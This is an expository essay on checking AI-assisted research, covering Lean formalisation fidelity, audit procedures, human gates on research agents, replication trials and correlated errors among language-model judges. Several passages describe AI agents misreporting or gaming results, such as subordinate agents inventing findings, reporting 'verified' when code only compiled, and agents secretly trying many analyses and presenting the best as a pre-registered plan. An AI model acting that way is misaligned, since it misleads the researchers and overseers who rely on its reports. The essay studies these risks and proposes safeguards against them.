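Suppose an author defines s as the smallest natural number n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers (including 0). The author then sets r = 1/(s + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but s doesn't exist, because x = n and y = 0 always solve the equation, so a faithful translator would have to refuse to translate the remark.

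Lean can accept a translation anyway. Its *infimum* operation gives the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, but returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this operation sets s = 0 and r = 1 without warning. The remark becomes 4 = 1 + 2 + 1, which is true but uses a value of r that the author never defined.

In this example it is easy to see that s doesn't exist. The general argument shows that no program can always find out:

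1. The author could have used any polynomial equation that contains n and some unknowns. To translate the definition faithfully, the AI must find out whether there is an n for which the equation has no solution.
2. For every computer program P, there is such an equation, with nine unknowns, that has a solution for a given n exactly when P eventually stops on input n. This follows from a theorem of Davis, Putnam, Robinson and Matiyasevich.
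3. For this equation, s exists exactly when there is an input on which P runs forever.
4. Take any program Q, and let P be a program that ignores its input and runs Q. Then s exists exactly when Q never stops.
5. An AI that could always tell whether s exists could therefore tell whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

Bastounis and colleagues prove the stronger result that even a device that solved Turing's problem wouldn't be enough. Such a device could test P on one input after another, but if P stopped on every input, the search for an exception would never end. They then construct harder and harder versions of the definition, without limit, which is what they mean by calling faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

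The theorem rules out a translator that handles every possible definition, always gives an answer and is never wrong. A translator that sometimes answers "I can't tell" is still possible, though the theorem doesn't show how often it would have to give that answer for ordinary papers. Authors usually prove that a number exists before they use it. One of Lean's ways of defining "the smallest number such that…" also requires a proof that such a number exists, so a careful translator could insist on that proof.

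The theorem also doesn't explain the mismatch in OpenAI's proof. Someone who has found both versions of Lemma 8.6 and can read their notations will see that one has m + 4 and the other m + 5. The mismatch was hard to find because there was so much material to compare. According to Deutschlandfunk Nova, the team noticed it only after two weeks of detailed checking.

### A procedure for checking fidelity

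Eigner and colleagues argue that because no algorithm can always settle fidelity, a person has to decide the remaining cases. The theorem is a weak reason for this, since people have no general method for telling whether programs stop either. Ambiguity is a better reason, because when a sentence has two reasonable readings, its author can say which one she meant, while a tool can only guess.

Their procedure begins by *freezing* the claims. Before any tool runs, the AI copies them word for word into a list that it may not change, so that it can't replace a hard claim with an easier one. It then writes a separate formulation for each tool from the frozen wording. If it translated one tool's code into another's language, it would also copy any misreading of the claim.

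Published default rules settle minor ambiguities, such as whether the natural numbers include 0. If one reading of a claim might be true and another false, the AI checks each as a separate claim. It also translates every artefact back into a literal sentence and compares that with the original claim. For example, a script that tests a formula only for a = 2 and b = 3 must be translated as a statement about those two numbers. This *back-translation* can be unfaithful, so a good match is only a hint that the artefact expresses the original claim.

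An auditor then compares the artefacts with the claims. The auditor can be another AI, but it works only from the source text, the frozen claims and the final artefacts, without the builder's explanations. Some acts need a person's approval, such as loosening a tolerance, silently repairing the author's argument or reporting "verified" when the code has only compiled.

The auditor also runs *perturbation tests*, which change one detail of an artefact at a time. Take the claim that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. If the auditor changes 6 to 12, the claim becomes false, because 2³ − 2 = 6. A check that still passes can't be testing the claim properly.

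Each claim finally gets one of five verdicts:

- *Faithful*: the auditor found no difference from the claim.
- *Proof changed*: the claim holds, but by another argument than the author's.
- *Not proven*: a faithful attempt failed, and the report lists the gaps.
- *Undecided*: nobody could establish whether the artefact matches the claim.
- *Statement changed*: the artefact establishes something else.

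If several labels apply, the auditor gives the one furthest down this list. A changed statement counts as the worst outcome because readers would mistake it for an answer to the author's question. The Lean version of Lemma 8.6 is a changed statement. OpenAI's main theorem would be a changed proof, if its formal statement matches the official problem.

A person makes decisions at four points. Before the run, she states the claims and what would count as success. Once the tools have finished, she reviews how the AI read each claim. After the audit, she decides what to do about every mismatch, and at the end she accepts or rejects the verdicts. When there are too many artefacts to read, she can focus on claims that have two readings or on which the tools disagree. Eigner and colleagues admit that she could then miss a claim that every tool misread in the same way.

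### A trial with two claims

On 21 October 2026, they tried part of the procedure on two short claims, the claim about n³ − n and the claim that the largest value of xe⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The AI couldn't tell whether 0.37 was meant to be exact or rounded, so it checked both readings. It used Lean and two systems for symbolic and numerical mathematics, Wolfram Language and MATLAB.

| Claim as run | Wolfram Language | MATLAB | Lean |
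|---|---|---|---|
| 6 divides n³ − n for every n | proved | proved, with one step unchecked | proved |
| The largest value is exactly 0.37 | refuted | inconclusive | refuted |
| The largest value rounds to 0.37 | proved | inconclusive | proved |

The largest value is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is true if 0.37 is rounded and false if it is exact. An AI that picked the rounded reading without saying so could have reported a simple success. MATLAB found the right value but couldn't prove that no other value is larger.

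For the claim about n³ − n, the MATLAB code wrote n as 6k plus a remainder from 0 to 5 and checked the six cases. The statement that these cases cover every number appeared only in a comment. The back-translation revealed this, and the AI marked it as a partial match.

This is very little evidence that the procedure works. The AI proposed both claims itself and wrote the back-translations and the formulations for all three tools. The researchers didn't run the audit on the example, so the trial tested neither the perturbation tests nor the five verdicts. The procedure is a sensible checklist, but they haven't measured how many mismatches it finds, how much time it takes, or what a careful reader would find without it. They also built a version for statistics but haven't evaluated it. They suggest that the next step should be a set of claims whose right verdicts are known in advance.

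### Scripts that test the wrong thing

The same problem can arise without a theorem prover. Suppose the statistician's school-hours paper says that he compared crash rates in 40 counties, but six of them don't record the time of day of a crash. His script still has a line that drops records without a time, left over from when he had the agent look at morning crashes separately. The 9% is therefore an estimate for 34 counties.

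The software may compute the estimate and its p-value correctly. If he repeats the analysis on the same 34 counties in another statistical package, the figures will agree. This confirms the arithmetic, but the sample is still not the one in the paper. A perturbation test would expose the mistake. He could double the number of crashes in one of the six counties and run the script again. If the 9% didn't change, the script was leaving out that county. It would be even quicker to have the script print the number of counties in the model.

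Software tests can miss a requirement in the same way. Suppose the student tests the joining code only on counties that changed their hours at the start of a school year. An agent could write code that applies the new hours to the whole school year of the change and still pass every test. But in a county that changed its hours in January, the code would wrongly count the previous autumn's crashes under the new hours. Eigner and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers made the tests for a standard set of programming problems more thorough, and many AI-written solutions that had counted as correct then failed.

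### Reading only the final statement

Mathematicians have a good reply to much of this worry. To know whether a theorem is true, a reader only has to check that the final statement and the definitions it uses are faithful, without comparing every lemma with the paper. The statement can be short even if its proof has millions of lines. If its definitions come from a library that people have used for years, many readers can check it, as specialists did with the statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

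The Lean community says that Mathlib's maintainers have checked its statements of famous theorems and conjectures. If someone proves a statement that isn't in Mathlib, a Lean expert has to confirm that the statement matches the claim.

Checking the final statement is probably also the best use of readers' attention. A commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) asked how far Lean's acceptance could be trusted. He then reported hearing from better-informed people that bugs in Lean seem to matter only in examples built to exploit them, and that a proof is more likely to fail because its statement was coded wrongly. This is informal testimony, but it fits the cases so far, in which the documented mismatches came from translation.

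The statement of OpenAI's main theorem takes more reading to check than that of Fermat's Last Theorem. Roughly, it says that for every positive viscosity (a fluid's internal friction), there are a smooth starting motion and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. The reader has to check how the code defines a solution, smoothness and energy. This is far less work than comparing the whole proof with the paper, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. But a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in her own work can't rely on the final statement, and has to use the Lean version, with its extra derivative, or check the written proof herself.

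Even when a formal statement matches the official problem exactly, that problem may not be the one people care about. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett), the mathematician Luis Silvestre says that OpenAI settled the Clay problem but not the most important one. Most experts wanted to know whether a fluid could reach unlimited speed without any external force. The official problem, written in 2000, allows a force, and OpenAI's proof depends on a very contrived one. Shortly afterwards, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can't work without such a force. Checking OpenAI's proof in Lean could not have revealed the difference between the official problem and the one experts cared about, because the Lean code matched the official problem.

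The school-hours team has no library of long-used definitions, but it can write its own one-page statement listing the counties, the drivers' ages, the treatment of missing records and what counts as a change in school hours. All three authors can read a page, but only one can read the 6,000 lines of code. If the page defined the date of a change as the first day pupils started later, the epidemiologist could ask the student where his dates came from.

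## How reliable are human-AI teams in empirical research, where no formal check exists?

Even if the student corrects his table of dates and all three authors agree on what the paper claims, they still won't know whether later school hours prevent crashes, and no proof assistant can check that. But researchers can have teams work under different rules and count how often experts find serious mistakes in the results.

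The rates from such trials aren't comparable, because "team" can mean a person who approves an AI's work at three points, three researchers sharing a chatbot, or agents working almost alone. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 86 papers on people working with AI and found that only 20 specified who could see the AI's output.

### Fixed code and human gates

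*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares two versions of a system that carries out a social science study from question to draft. Both versions used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and gave the same instructions to the agents they shared. In the constrained version, the model did only the reasoning, such as proposing questions, criticising designs and writing up results, while fixed code prepared the data and calculated the estimates. The work also had to pass three *human gates*, where a person had to approve the research question, the strategy for showing cause and effect, and publication before the work could continue. In the unconstrained version, the model wrote its own code for the data and estimates, and nobody had to approve the work.

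The researchers ran both versions, unconstrained and constrained, 25 times on each of four datasets. Three experts judged whether the data could answer the question, whether the design supported a causal claim, and whether the text matched the results and cited real sources. They found a critical failure in 72 of the 100 unconstrained runs and 16 of the 100 constrained ones.

| Dataset | Mentions in PubMed | Failures, constrained | Failures, unconstrained |
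|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 18,601 | 12% | 64% |
| China Health and Nutrition Survey | 15,772 | 16% | 72% |
| China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study | 5,175 | 20% | 64% |
| Liaoning population registers, about 1749–1909 | 2 | 16% | 88% |

Zhu and colleagues predicted that the constraints would help most with data unlike anything the model had trained on. They couldn't see the training data, so they used each dataset's mentions in PubMed, a database of medical literature, as a rough guide. The gap was indeed largest for the Liaoning registers, at 72 percentage points. But the pattern depends on that one dataset, because among the other three, the one with the fewest mentions had the smallest gap.

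Invented references or facts were the most common main defect in the unconstrained runs, with 21 cases compared with 3 in the constrained runs. A newer model might avoid many of these without any gates. But even if they all disappeared, at least 51 unconstrained runs would still have failed for other reasons, compared with at least 13 constrained ones. The constrained runs' advantage might therefore survive a change of model, but this experiment can't show that, and Zhu and colleagues expect the exact rates to vary.

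### When refusing to publish counts as success

In one constrained run, the system studied whether a health insurance scheme in rural China had affected inflammation. It compared rural residents, who were eligible, with urban residents, who weren't, before and after the scheme began. This comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, and the fixed code showed that they were already diverging. The early drafts understated this problem. AI reviewers treated it as a serious defect in later rounds, and the person at the last gate refused to approve the paper.

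The experiment counts such a refusal as a success, so a person who refused every paper would have a failure rate of zero. The failure rate is a reasonable measure of how often a bad paper gets out, but it doesn't show how often the team produces a good one.

Zhu and colleagues don't report how many runs ended in refusal, but their other figures imply a minimum. In the constrained version, 35 of the 100 runs failed the criterion for causal claims, yet only 16 runs counted as failures. At least 19 runs must have counted as successes despite an inadequate design, presumably because somebody refused to publish them. If so, at most 81 papers got through, and the 16 defective ones were at least about a fifth of them. At most 65 of the 100 runs produced a paper that met all three criteria. That is still far better than the 28 in the unconstrained version, but less impressive than a 16% failure rate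 suggests.

The experts weren't told which version had produced a given record, but they could identify a constrained run when it ended with a refusal, because only constrained runs could end that way. The constrained version also had extra AI agents attached to its gates, which makes it harder to say how much the people contributed.

In another 80 runs on two of the datasets, the researchers kept both the gates and the fixed code, removed one of them or removed both, with 20 runs for each combination. Four runs failed with both safeguards, seven without the gates, nine without the fixed code and 14 without either. Overall, failures rose from 11 in 40 with the fixed code to 23 in 40 without it, and from 13 in 40 with the gates to 21 in 40 without them. If the fixed code made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 80. For the gates, the probability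 is about one in nine, so this is weak evidence that gates help by themselves, especially since refusals count in their favour.

It is also unclear why fixed code would help so much. In the main experiment, data processing was the main defect in only one failed run of each version. But each failed run received only one main label, so bad code may have contributed to failures with other labels.

### A formula for dividing attention

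Zhu and colleagues also propose a formula for how a researcher should divide her attention. For each part of the project, she spends a share λ at a gate and the rest, 1 − λ, on general supervision. The agent produces n candidate outputs and picks the best. The quality Q of the result is then given by

ln Q = ln Q₀ + ψ_Z(1 − λ) − χ n e^(−ψ_A λ).

Here Q₀ is the quality before supervision and coordination costs, ψ_Z measures how productive general supervision is, and ψ_A measures how productive the gate is. The last term is the burden of coordinating the candidates, and attention at the gate reduces this burden. The number χ (chi) is larger when the candidates are closer in quality.

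Moving a little attention to the gate loses ψ_Z in general supervision and gains χ n ψ_A e^(−ψ_A λ) from the lighter burden. The best division is where the loss equals the gain:

λ* = (1/ψ_A) × ln(χ n ψ_A / ψ_Z).

Suppose χ = 2, ψ_A = 4 and ψ_Z = 2. With five candidates, the researcher should spend ln(20)/4, or about 75%, of her attention at the gate. With ten, the share rises to about 92%. If χ n ψ_A is no larger than ψ_Z, the formula gives zero or less, so she shouldn't have a gate.

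The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed burden, whose form Zhu and colleagues chose for simplicity. It isn't obvious why ten similar candidates should be harder to coordinate than ten very different ones. They also assume that the agent can recognise the best candidate and that candidates' qualities are independent draws from a *Fréchet distribution*, in which a few draws are far better than the rest. But if the agent misunderstands the task, all its candidates may share the mistake. The experiment doesn't test the formula, because the researchers didn't measure any of its four quantities or vary the division of attention. The formula is best read as an argument that gates become more valuable as agents produce more alternatives.

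### Reproducing published studies with and without AI

A supervisor might instead ask a second team to check a finished study. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested whether AI helps teams do this. At seven events in 2024, they randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social science article, find mistakes in its code or data, and propose two further analyses to test its conclusions.

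Human-only teams couldn't use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and weren't allowed to read the article, the code or the data themselves.

| Result | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the selected results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes taken, if successful | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
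| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good further analyses | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Researchers with ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could affect the article's claims) as researchers without it. This difference is less certain than the difference in reproduction rates, because the number of errors varied widely between teams. A simple comparison gives a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold, though it falls to 0.006 after adjusting for things like participants' seniority and the event they attended.

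The AI-assisted teams that used ChatGPT more tended to find more errors than those that used it less, which doesn't fit the explanation that teams relied too much on the AI. But these differences weren't statistically significant, so they can't confirm or rule out that explanation.

On average, teams missed 85% of the errors the organisers already knew about. AI-led teams missed about 15 percentage points more than human-only teams, so even the human-only teams must have missed most of the known errors. A few hours of expert review that turns up nothing is therefore weak evidence that a study has no errors.

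The trial used only 12 studies, which the organisers didn't choose at random. Participants became co-authors of the paper regardless of how well they did, so some may not have tried hard. The AI-led condition is out of date, because people had to pass files and error messages to a 2024 chatbot. Today's agents can open the files and run the code themselves.

Newer models do better at reproducing results. The title of the June 2026 paper *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* is one sign of this. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which agents reproduced published research far better than they could two years earlier. But an agent that is good at rerunning code can still be bad at noticing errors in it.

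A fair test should also include studies that don't reproduce, because otherwise an agent that always reports success will look perfect. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a trial with 20 papers that deliberately included two with known problems. The evaluators weren't told which two.

### Good engineering, bad conclusions

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a harder task. They took research questions from two papers that other scientists had not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data fall outside what a certain kind of prediction model can handle. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The scientists who wrote the papers then reviewed what the agents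 wrote.

The agents handled all the engineering. They searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired computing problems as they arose. The researchers did step in for a bug in the software that ran the agents, and they later asked for a more readable draft. Nine of the eleven colleagues surveyed before the experiment had expected technical errors that the agents couldn't resolve.

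The reviewers nevertheless scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to those in the original papers. But they tested them on small samples that were artificial or hand-picked, and gave up on the most ambitious ideas within ten hours. In the study of changing data, an agent tried several warning signals without success and concluded, without enough evidence, that no signal of that type would work.

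These papers could be rejected without any evidence that the agents had lied. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper more convincing. Five times, a subordinate agent invented or misreported something, and each time the main agent caught it before the final draft. One agent also wrote a script that reproduced every result in its paper. But a paper's conclusion may not follow from its results even when the numbers are right and the script works.

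Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approaches to the questions. No human researchers were given six days to attempt the questions for comparison, and the agents had to hand in a paper even if they had nothing worth publishing. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Still, when the team repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent again ran experiments that were too small and made no original contribution. It spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days.

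### Choices that nobody recorded

One reviewer wrote that an agent's results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices", meaning choices made after seeing the data. Such choices can make a chance result look like a discovery, even if the agent hides nothing.

At the usual 5% level, a test of an effect that doesn't exist comes out positive 5% of the time. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests of this kind, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If she reports only one positive test, her readers will think the risk was 5%.

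The school-hours team has plenty of analyses to choose from. Suppose the statistician could reasonably use any of four groups of comparison counties, three age ranges, three ways to handle missing ages, three time periods, two definitions of a crash and five models. That makes

4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 1,080 analyses.

If school hours had no effect, about 54 of these would pass the test on average. Many of the analyses use the same crashes, so their results aren't independent and the passes might come in clusters, but this doesn't change the average.

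A person might tire after trying a handful of these, but Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent can try thousands. Their system needed at most 25 minutes and $1.50 for a complete run, including the draft. Fitting one more model to already prepared data takes much less time and money.

This can happen without dishonesty. Suppose an agent gets a disappointing estimate, looks for a mistake, and finds that some crash records lack an age. It removes those records, and the effect becomes significant. Removing them may be reasonable, but the agent might never have looked for a mistake if the first result had been exciting.

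Choosing the analyses that pass also exaggerates effects that are real. Suppose later school hours reduce crashes by 3%, and the estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. An estimate then passes the test only if it shows a reduction of at least about 5.9%, which is almost twice the true effect.

If the statistician knows that the team ran 20 tests, he can correct by requiring each to pass at 0.25% instead of 5%. The chance of any false positive is then at most 20 × 0.25% = 5%, even if the tests overlap. But teams working with AI may not keep count. In Sankaran and Banerjee's 100-minute research sprint, observers recorded no decision for most of the AI's contributions. The two researchers propose making such decisions visible to the whole team at shared checkpoints, but they haven't tested whether this improves research.

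The sprint also shows how easily a team can produce more drafts. While the three teams worked, an automated system produced a complete paper from the same problem statement, with nobody evaluating it along the way. No one scored the papers for quality, so the sprint can't show whether the teams did better than the system.

### Choosing the analysis in advance

The team can avoid the problem through *pre-specification*, which means writing down its question, sample, model and main test before anyone sees the results. If the team then runs only that test, an effect that doesn't exist has a 5% chance of passing, however many other analyses an agent could have tried. Readers don't need to know why the agent suggested this model, because the results couldn't have influenced the choice.

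Two of Zhu and colleagues' gates work this way. The person must choose a research question before seeing any estimates, and approve the causal strategy before seeing the final estimates. A workflow can hide the results until someone approves the plan, whereas a team that only promises to plan ahead can break that promise without noticing.

If an agent can open the crash records while it writes the plan, it could try all 1,080 analyses and then present the best one as its plan. So the student should keep the crash counts in a folder that the agent can't open until the plan is final. A record of the agent's commands would also help, but only if the software keeps it automatically and the agent can't edit it.

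Pre-specifying a plan doesn't make it good. If the team commits in advance to using the dates of school board votes, it can't pick dates to suit the result, but it will still be using the wrong dates. The team can depart from the plan when it discovers such a mistake, as long as it reports the change and the result under the original plan.

### Testing on data the agent hasn't seen

When the team doesn't know enough to choose an analysis in advance, it can divide the 40 counties at random into two groups of 20. An agent explores the first group freely and proposes one analysis, which the statistician runs once on the second group. Data set aside in this way are called *held-out* data.

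Even if the agent tried a million analyses on the first 20 counties, it couldn't pick one to fit chance patterns in the other 20, so a false finding still has only a 5% chance of passing the final test. But if the statistician tests five proposals on the held-out counties and reports the best, that chance can rise to 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%. It can also rise if he shows the agent a disappointing result and asks it to try again on the same counties.

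The main drawback of holding out half the counties is lower precision. Suppose the 9% reduction has a standard error of 3 points when the team uses all 40 counties. With half as much data, the standard error grows to about 3 × √2 ≈ 4.2 points. If the true effect is 9%, the final test will then detect it only a little more than half the time, so a nonsignificant result in the held-out counties would be poor evidence that school hours don't matter.

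Held-out data also can't reveal a mistake that affects both groups of counties. The same false effect may appear in both if the student's table uses the wrong dates everywhere, or if a new state law made teenage driving safer in the year when most schools changed their hours. And if the crash records were public, the model might have learned about them in training, even if the student never gave it the file.

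### Rerunning the code

If the team publishes its data and code, anyone can run the code on the data and see whether it produces the 9%. If it does, the number wasn't invented or miscopied, whichever person or agent wrote the code. A critic can also change one choice at a time, or run all 1,080 analyses and see how many show an effect. If the estimate is close to 9% in nearly all of them, the team probably didn't get it by picking a favorable analysis.

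But the published code usually contains only the analysis that the team kept, so it doesn't show how many others an agent tried and deleted. Rerunning the code can also reproduce a mistake. Brodeur and colleagues used articles with known coding errors, yet the organisers had reproduced the selected results with only small adjustments, such as changing file locations. The human-only teams' 94% success rate therefore doesn't mean that 94% of the findings were right.

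Writing new code from the article's description is a stronger check, because the second programmer won't automatically copy the first one's mistakes, but it is also harder. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) attributes many failures to reproduce results to details that articles leave out, such as how the researchers treated missing values or which people they excluded. The paper's AI system writes code, runs it and revises it if it fails or its output doesn't match the article's. But if the system keeps revising its choices until it gets the published number, it is searching for an analysis that agrees with the article. The match would be more convincing if the system had to finalize its code before seeing that number.

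### Collecting new data

A team can learn the most by repeating the study with data that didn't exist when it chose the analysis. Neither the researchers nor the AI could have fitted the analysis to these data, and the AI can't have seen them in training.

To see how much a replication of this kind can add, imagine 1,000 proposed effects, of which 100 are real. Suppose a single test detects a real effect 80% of the time and wrongly accepts a false one 5% of the time. Suppose also that a team runs 20 independent tests on each effect and keeps the best result, so that it finds all 100 real effects but also wrongly accepts 64% of the 900 false ones.

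| Effects that pass | Real | False | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pre-specified test | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| One pre-specified test, then a replication | 64 | 2 | 97% |
| Best of 20 tests | 100 | 577 | 15% |
| Best of 20 tests, then a replication | 80 | 29 | 73% |

A replication helps in both cases, but even after a successful one, only 73% of the effects found by searching are real. A second successful replication would raise that share to about 98%. These percentages depend on the invented starting figures, especially the assumption that one proposal in ten is right. If agents produce many more proposals and a smaller share are right, each positive result deserves less confidence.

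The table assumes that a false effect passes a replication only by chance. It may also pass because the new study has the same flaw as the first. Suppose counties tend to improve their roads around the time they change their school hours. A study of 40 new counties could again find fewer crashes, and so could a third study, even if later hours prevented none. To separate the effect of later hours from that of better roads, researchers could persuade a large group of districts to start school later and choose at random which ones do so first. Road improvements would then be about as common in the districts that change first as in those that wait.

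That kind of experiment is slow and expensive, and checks that cost less still take a lot of work. *PaperRepro* (2026) notes that reproducing 110 social science papers involved 347 researchers, and that a project to replicate 100 psychology studies took more than five years. AI could reduce some of this work by preparing data and writing code. But if the team checking a study uses the same agent as the original team, it may repeat the original team's mistakes.

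## How much does each additional checker add?

A second check is worth having if it catches mistakes that the first missed. Suppose agents like those in the school-hours paper produce 1,000 outputs, of which 700 are sound and 300 have a serious flaw. A checker, which could be a person or another AI system, passes 95% of the sound outputs and catches 80% of the flawed ones, so 665 sound outputs and 60 flawed ones pass. An output that passes has about a 92% chance (665/725) of being sound, up from 70% before the check.

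### What a second pass is worth

A second checker now looks at the 725 outputs that passed. How much it adds depends mostly on how many of the 60 missed flaws it catches.

| Second checker | Flawed outputs that pass both | Chance that an output passing both is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of what the first missed | 12 | 98% |
| Catches 30% of what the first missed | 42 | 94% |
| Repeats the first one's verdicts | 60 | 92% |

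In the top row, the checkers are independent, so the second is equally likely to catch a flaw whether or not the first missed it. But all three second checkers could each catch 80% of the 300 flaws. The one in the middle row would do so if it caught 18 of the 60 that the first missed and 222 of the other 240. Testing each checker separately therefore can't show how much the second one adds.

The odds that an output is sound start at 700 to 300, or 2.33. A sound output is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 times as likely to pass as a flawed one, so a pass multiplies the odds by 4.75, to about 11. A pass from a second, independent checker multiplies them by 4.75 again, to about 53. If the second checker catches only 30% of what the first missed, its pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.70 ≈ 1.36.

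More checkers don't help with a flaw that none of them can recognise. Suppose that 30 of the 60 missed flaws are like this, and that each new checker independently catches eight-ninths of the rest. The chance that an output that passes is sound reaches about 95% after two checkers and barely rises after a third. It then falls, to 93% after ten, because each checker also wrongly rejects 5% of the sound outputs while the 30 flawed ones keep passing.

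### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers had to think about independence long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several people write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority's answer counts as correct. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

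Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as one would expect if they had failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Some students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. When the researchers asked which parts were hardest, the students gave similar answers.

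A second program would still have helped a great deal. Going by the published counts, an average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and an average pair failed together on about 13. So when one program failed, a second was right about 98% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, an average pair would have failed together on fewer than one input in a million, a difference that matters if the program controls missiles. Knight and Leveson concluded that a set of programs may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but cautioned that their result might not extend to other problems.

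Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting again with multiple versions of a program, now that language models can write them cheaply. But versions written by the same model may share the same misunderstandings.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Different models often make the same mistakes, so using them as checkers helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

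A judge that works out its own answer will accept another model's wrong answer if both made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model as the judge and grading the others against its answers. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the judge's own company. It also understated the accuracy of better models, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever the judge had erred.

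In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. They measured each judge's similarity to each model by how much more often the two agreed on multiple-choice versions of the questions than their accuracies would predict. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51% compared with 41%).

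Both studies also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies. The difficulty of the questions probably isn't the main reason, because Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

### How many votes is a panel worth?

Later studies express the loss of independence as an *effective number* of judges. Let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. The error rate of n such judges, averaged over the panel, varies as much as that of

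n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The n − 1 appears because each judge's errors are correlated with those of n − 1 others. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so if ρ is 0.4, no panel is worth more than 2.5 independent judges, however large it is.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied two panels, one of five small open models with two prompts each and one of three leading models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5). *SynthAVE* (2026) reports on a panel that checked labels for products sold online.

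| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, product labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Kohli's judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. People disagree about many of these sentences, so some answers counted as wrong may be reasonable readings.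 But on another task with more definite answers, the nine judges were still worth only about two independent ones.

The three leading models each chose the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation of 0.56 between their errors implies that when one model erred, each of the others also erred about 60% of the time. A second model from a different company would therefore have caught only about 40% of the first one's mistakes, which is not much better than the middle row of the first table.

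Hossain and colleagues point out that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be. The 21-judge panel was more accurate than any of its members, while Kohli's panel did clearly worse than its best member on two of three sets of sentences. An independent checker also has to be accurate to be useful. The small open models were right only about two-thirds of the time, although their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of leading models. These figures imply that one of them would catch a little over half of a leading model's mistakes and object to about a third of its correct answers.

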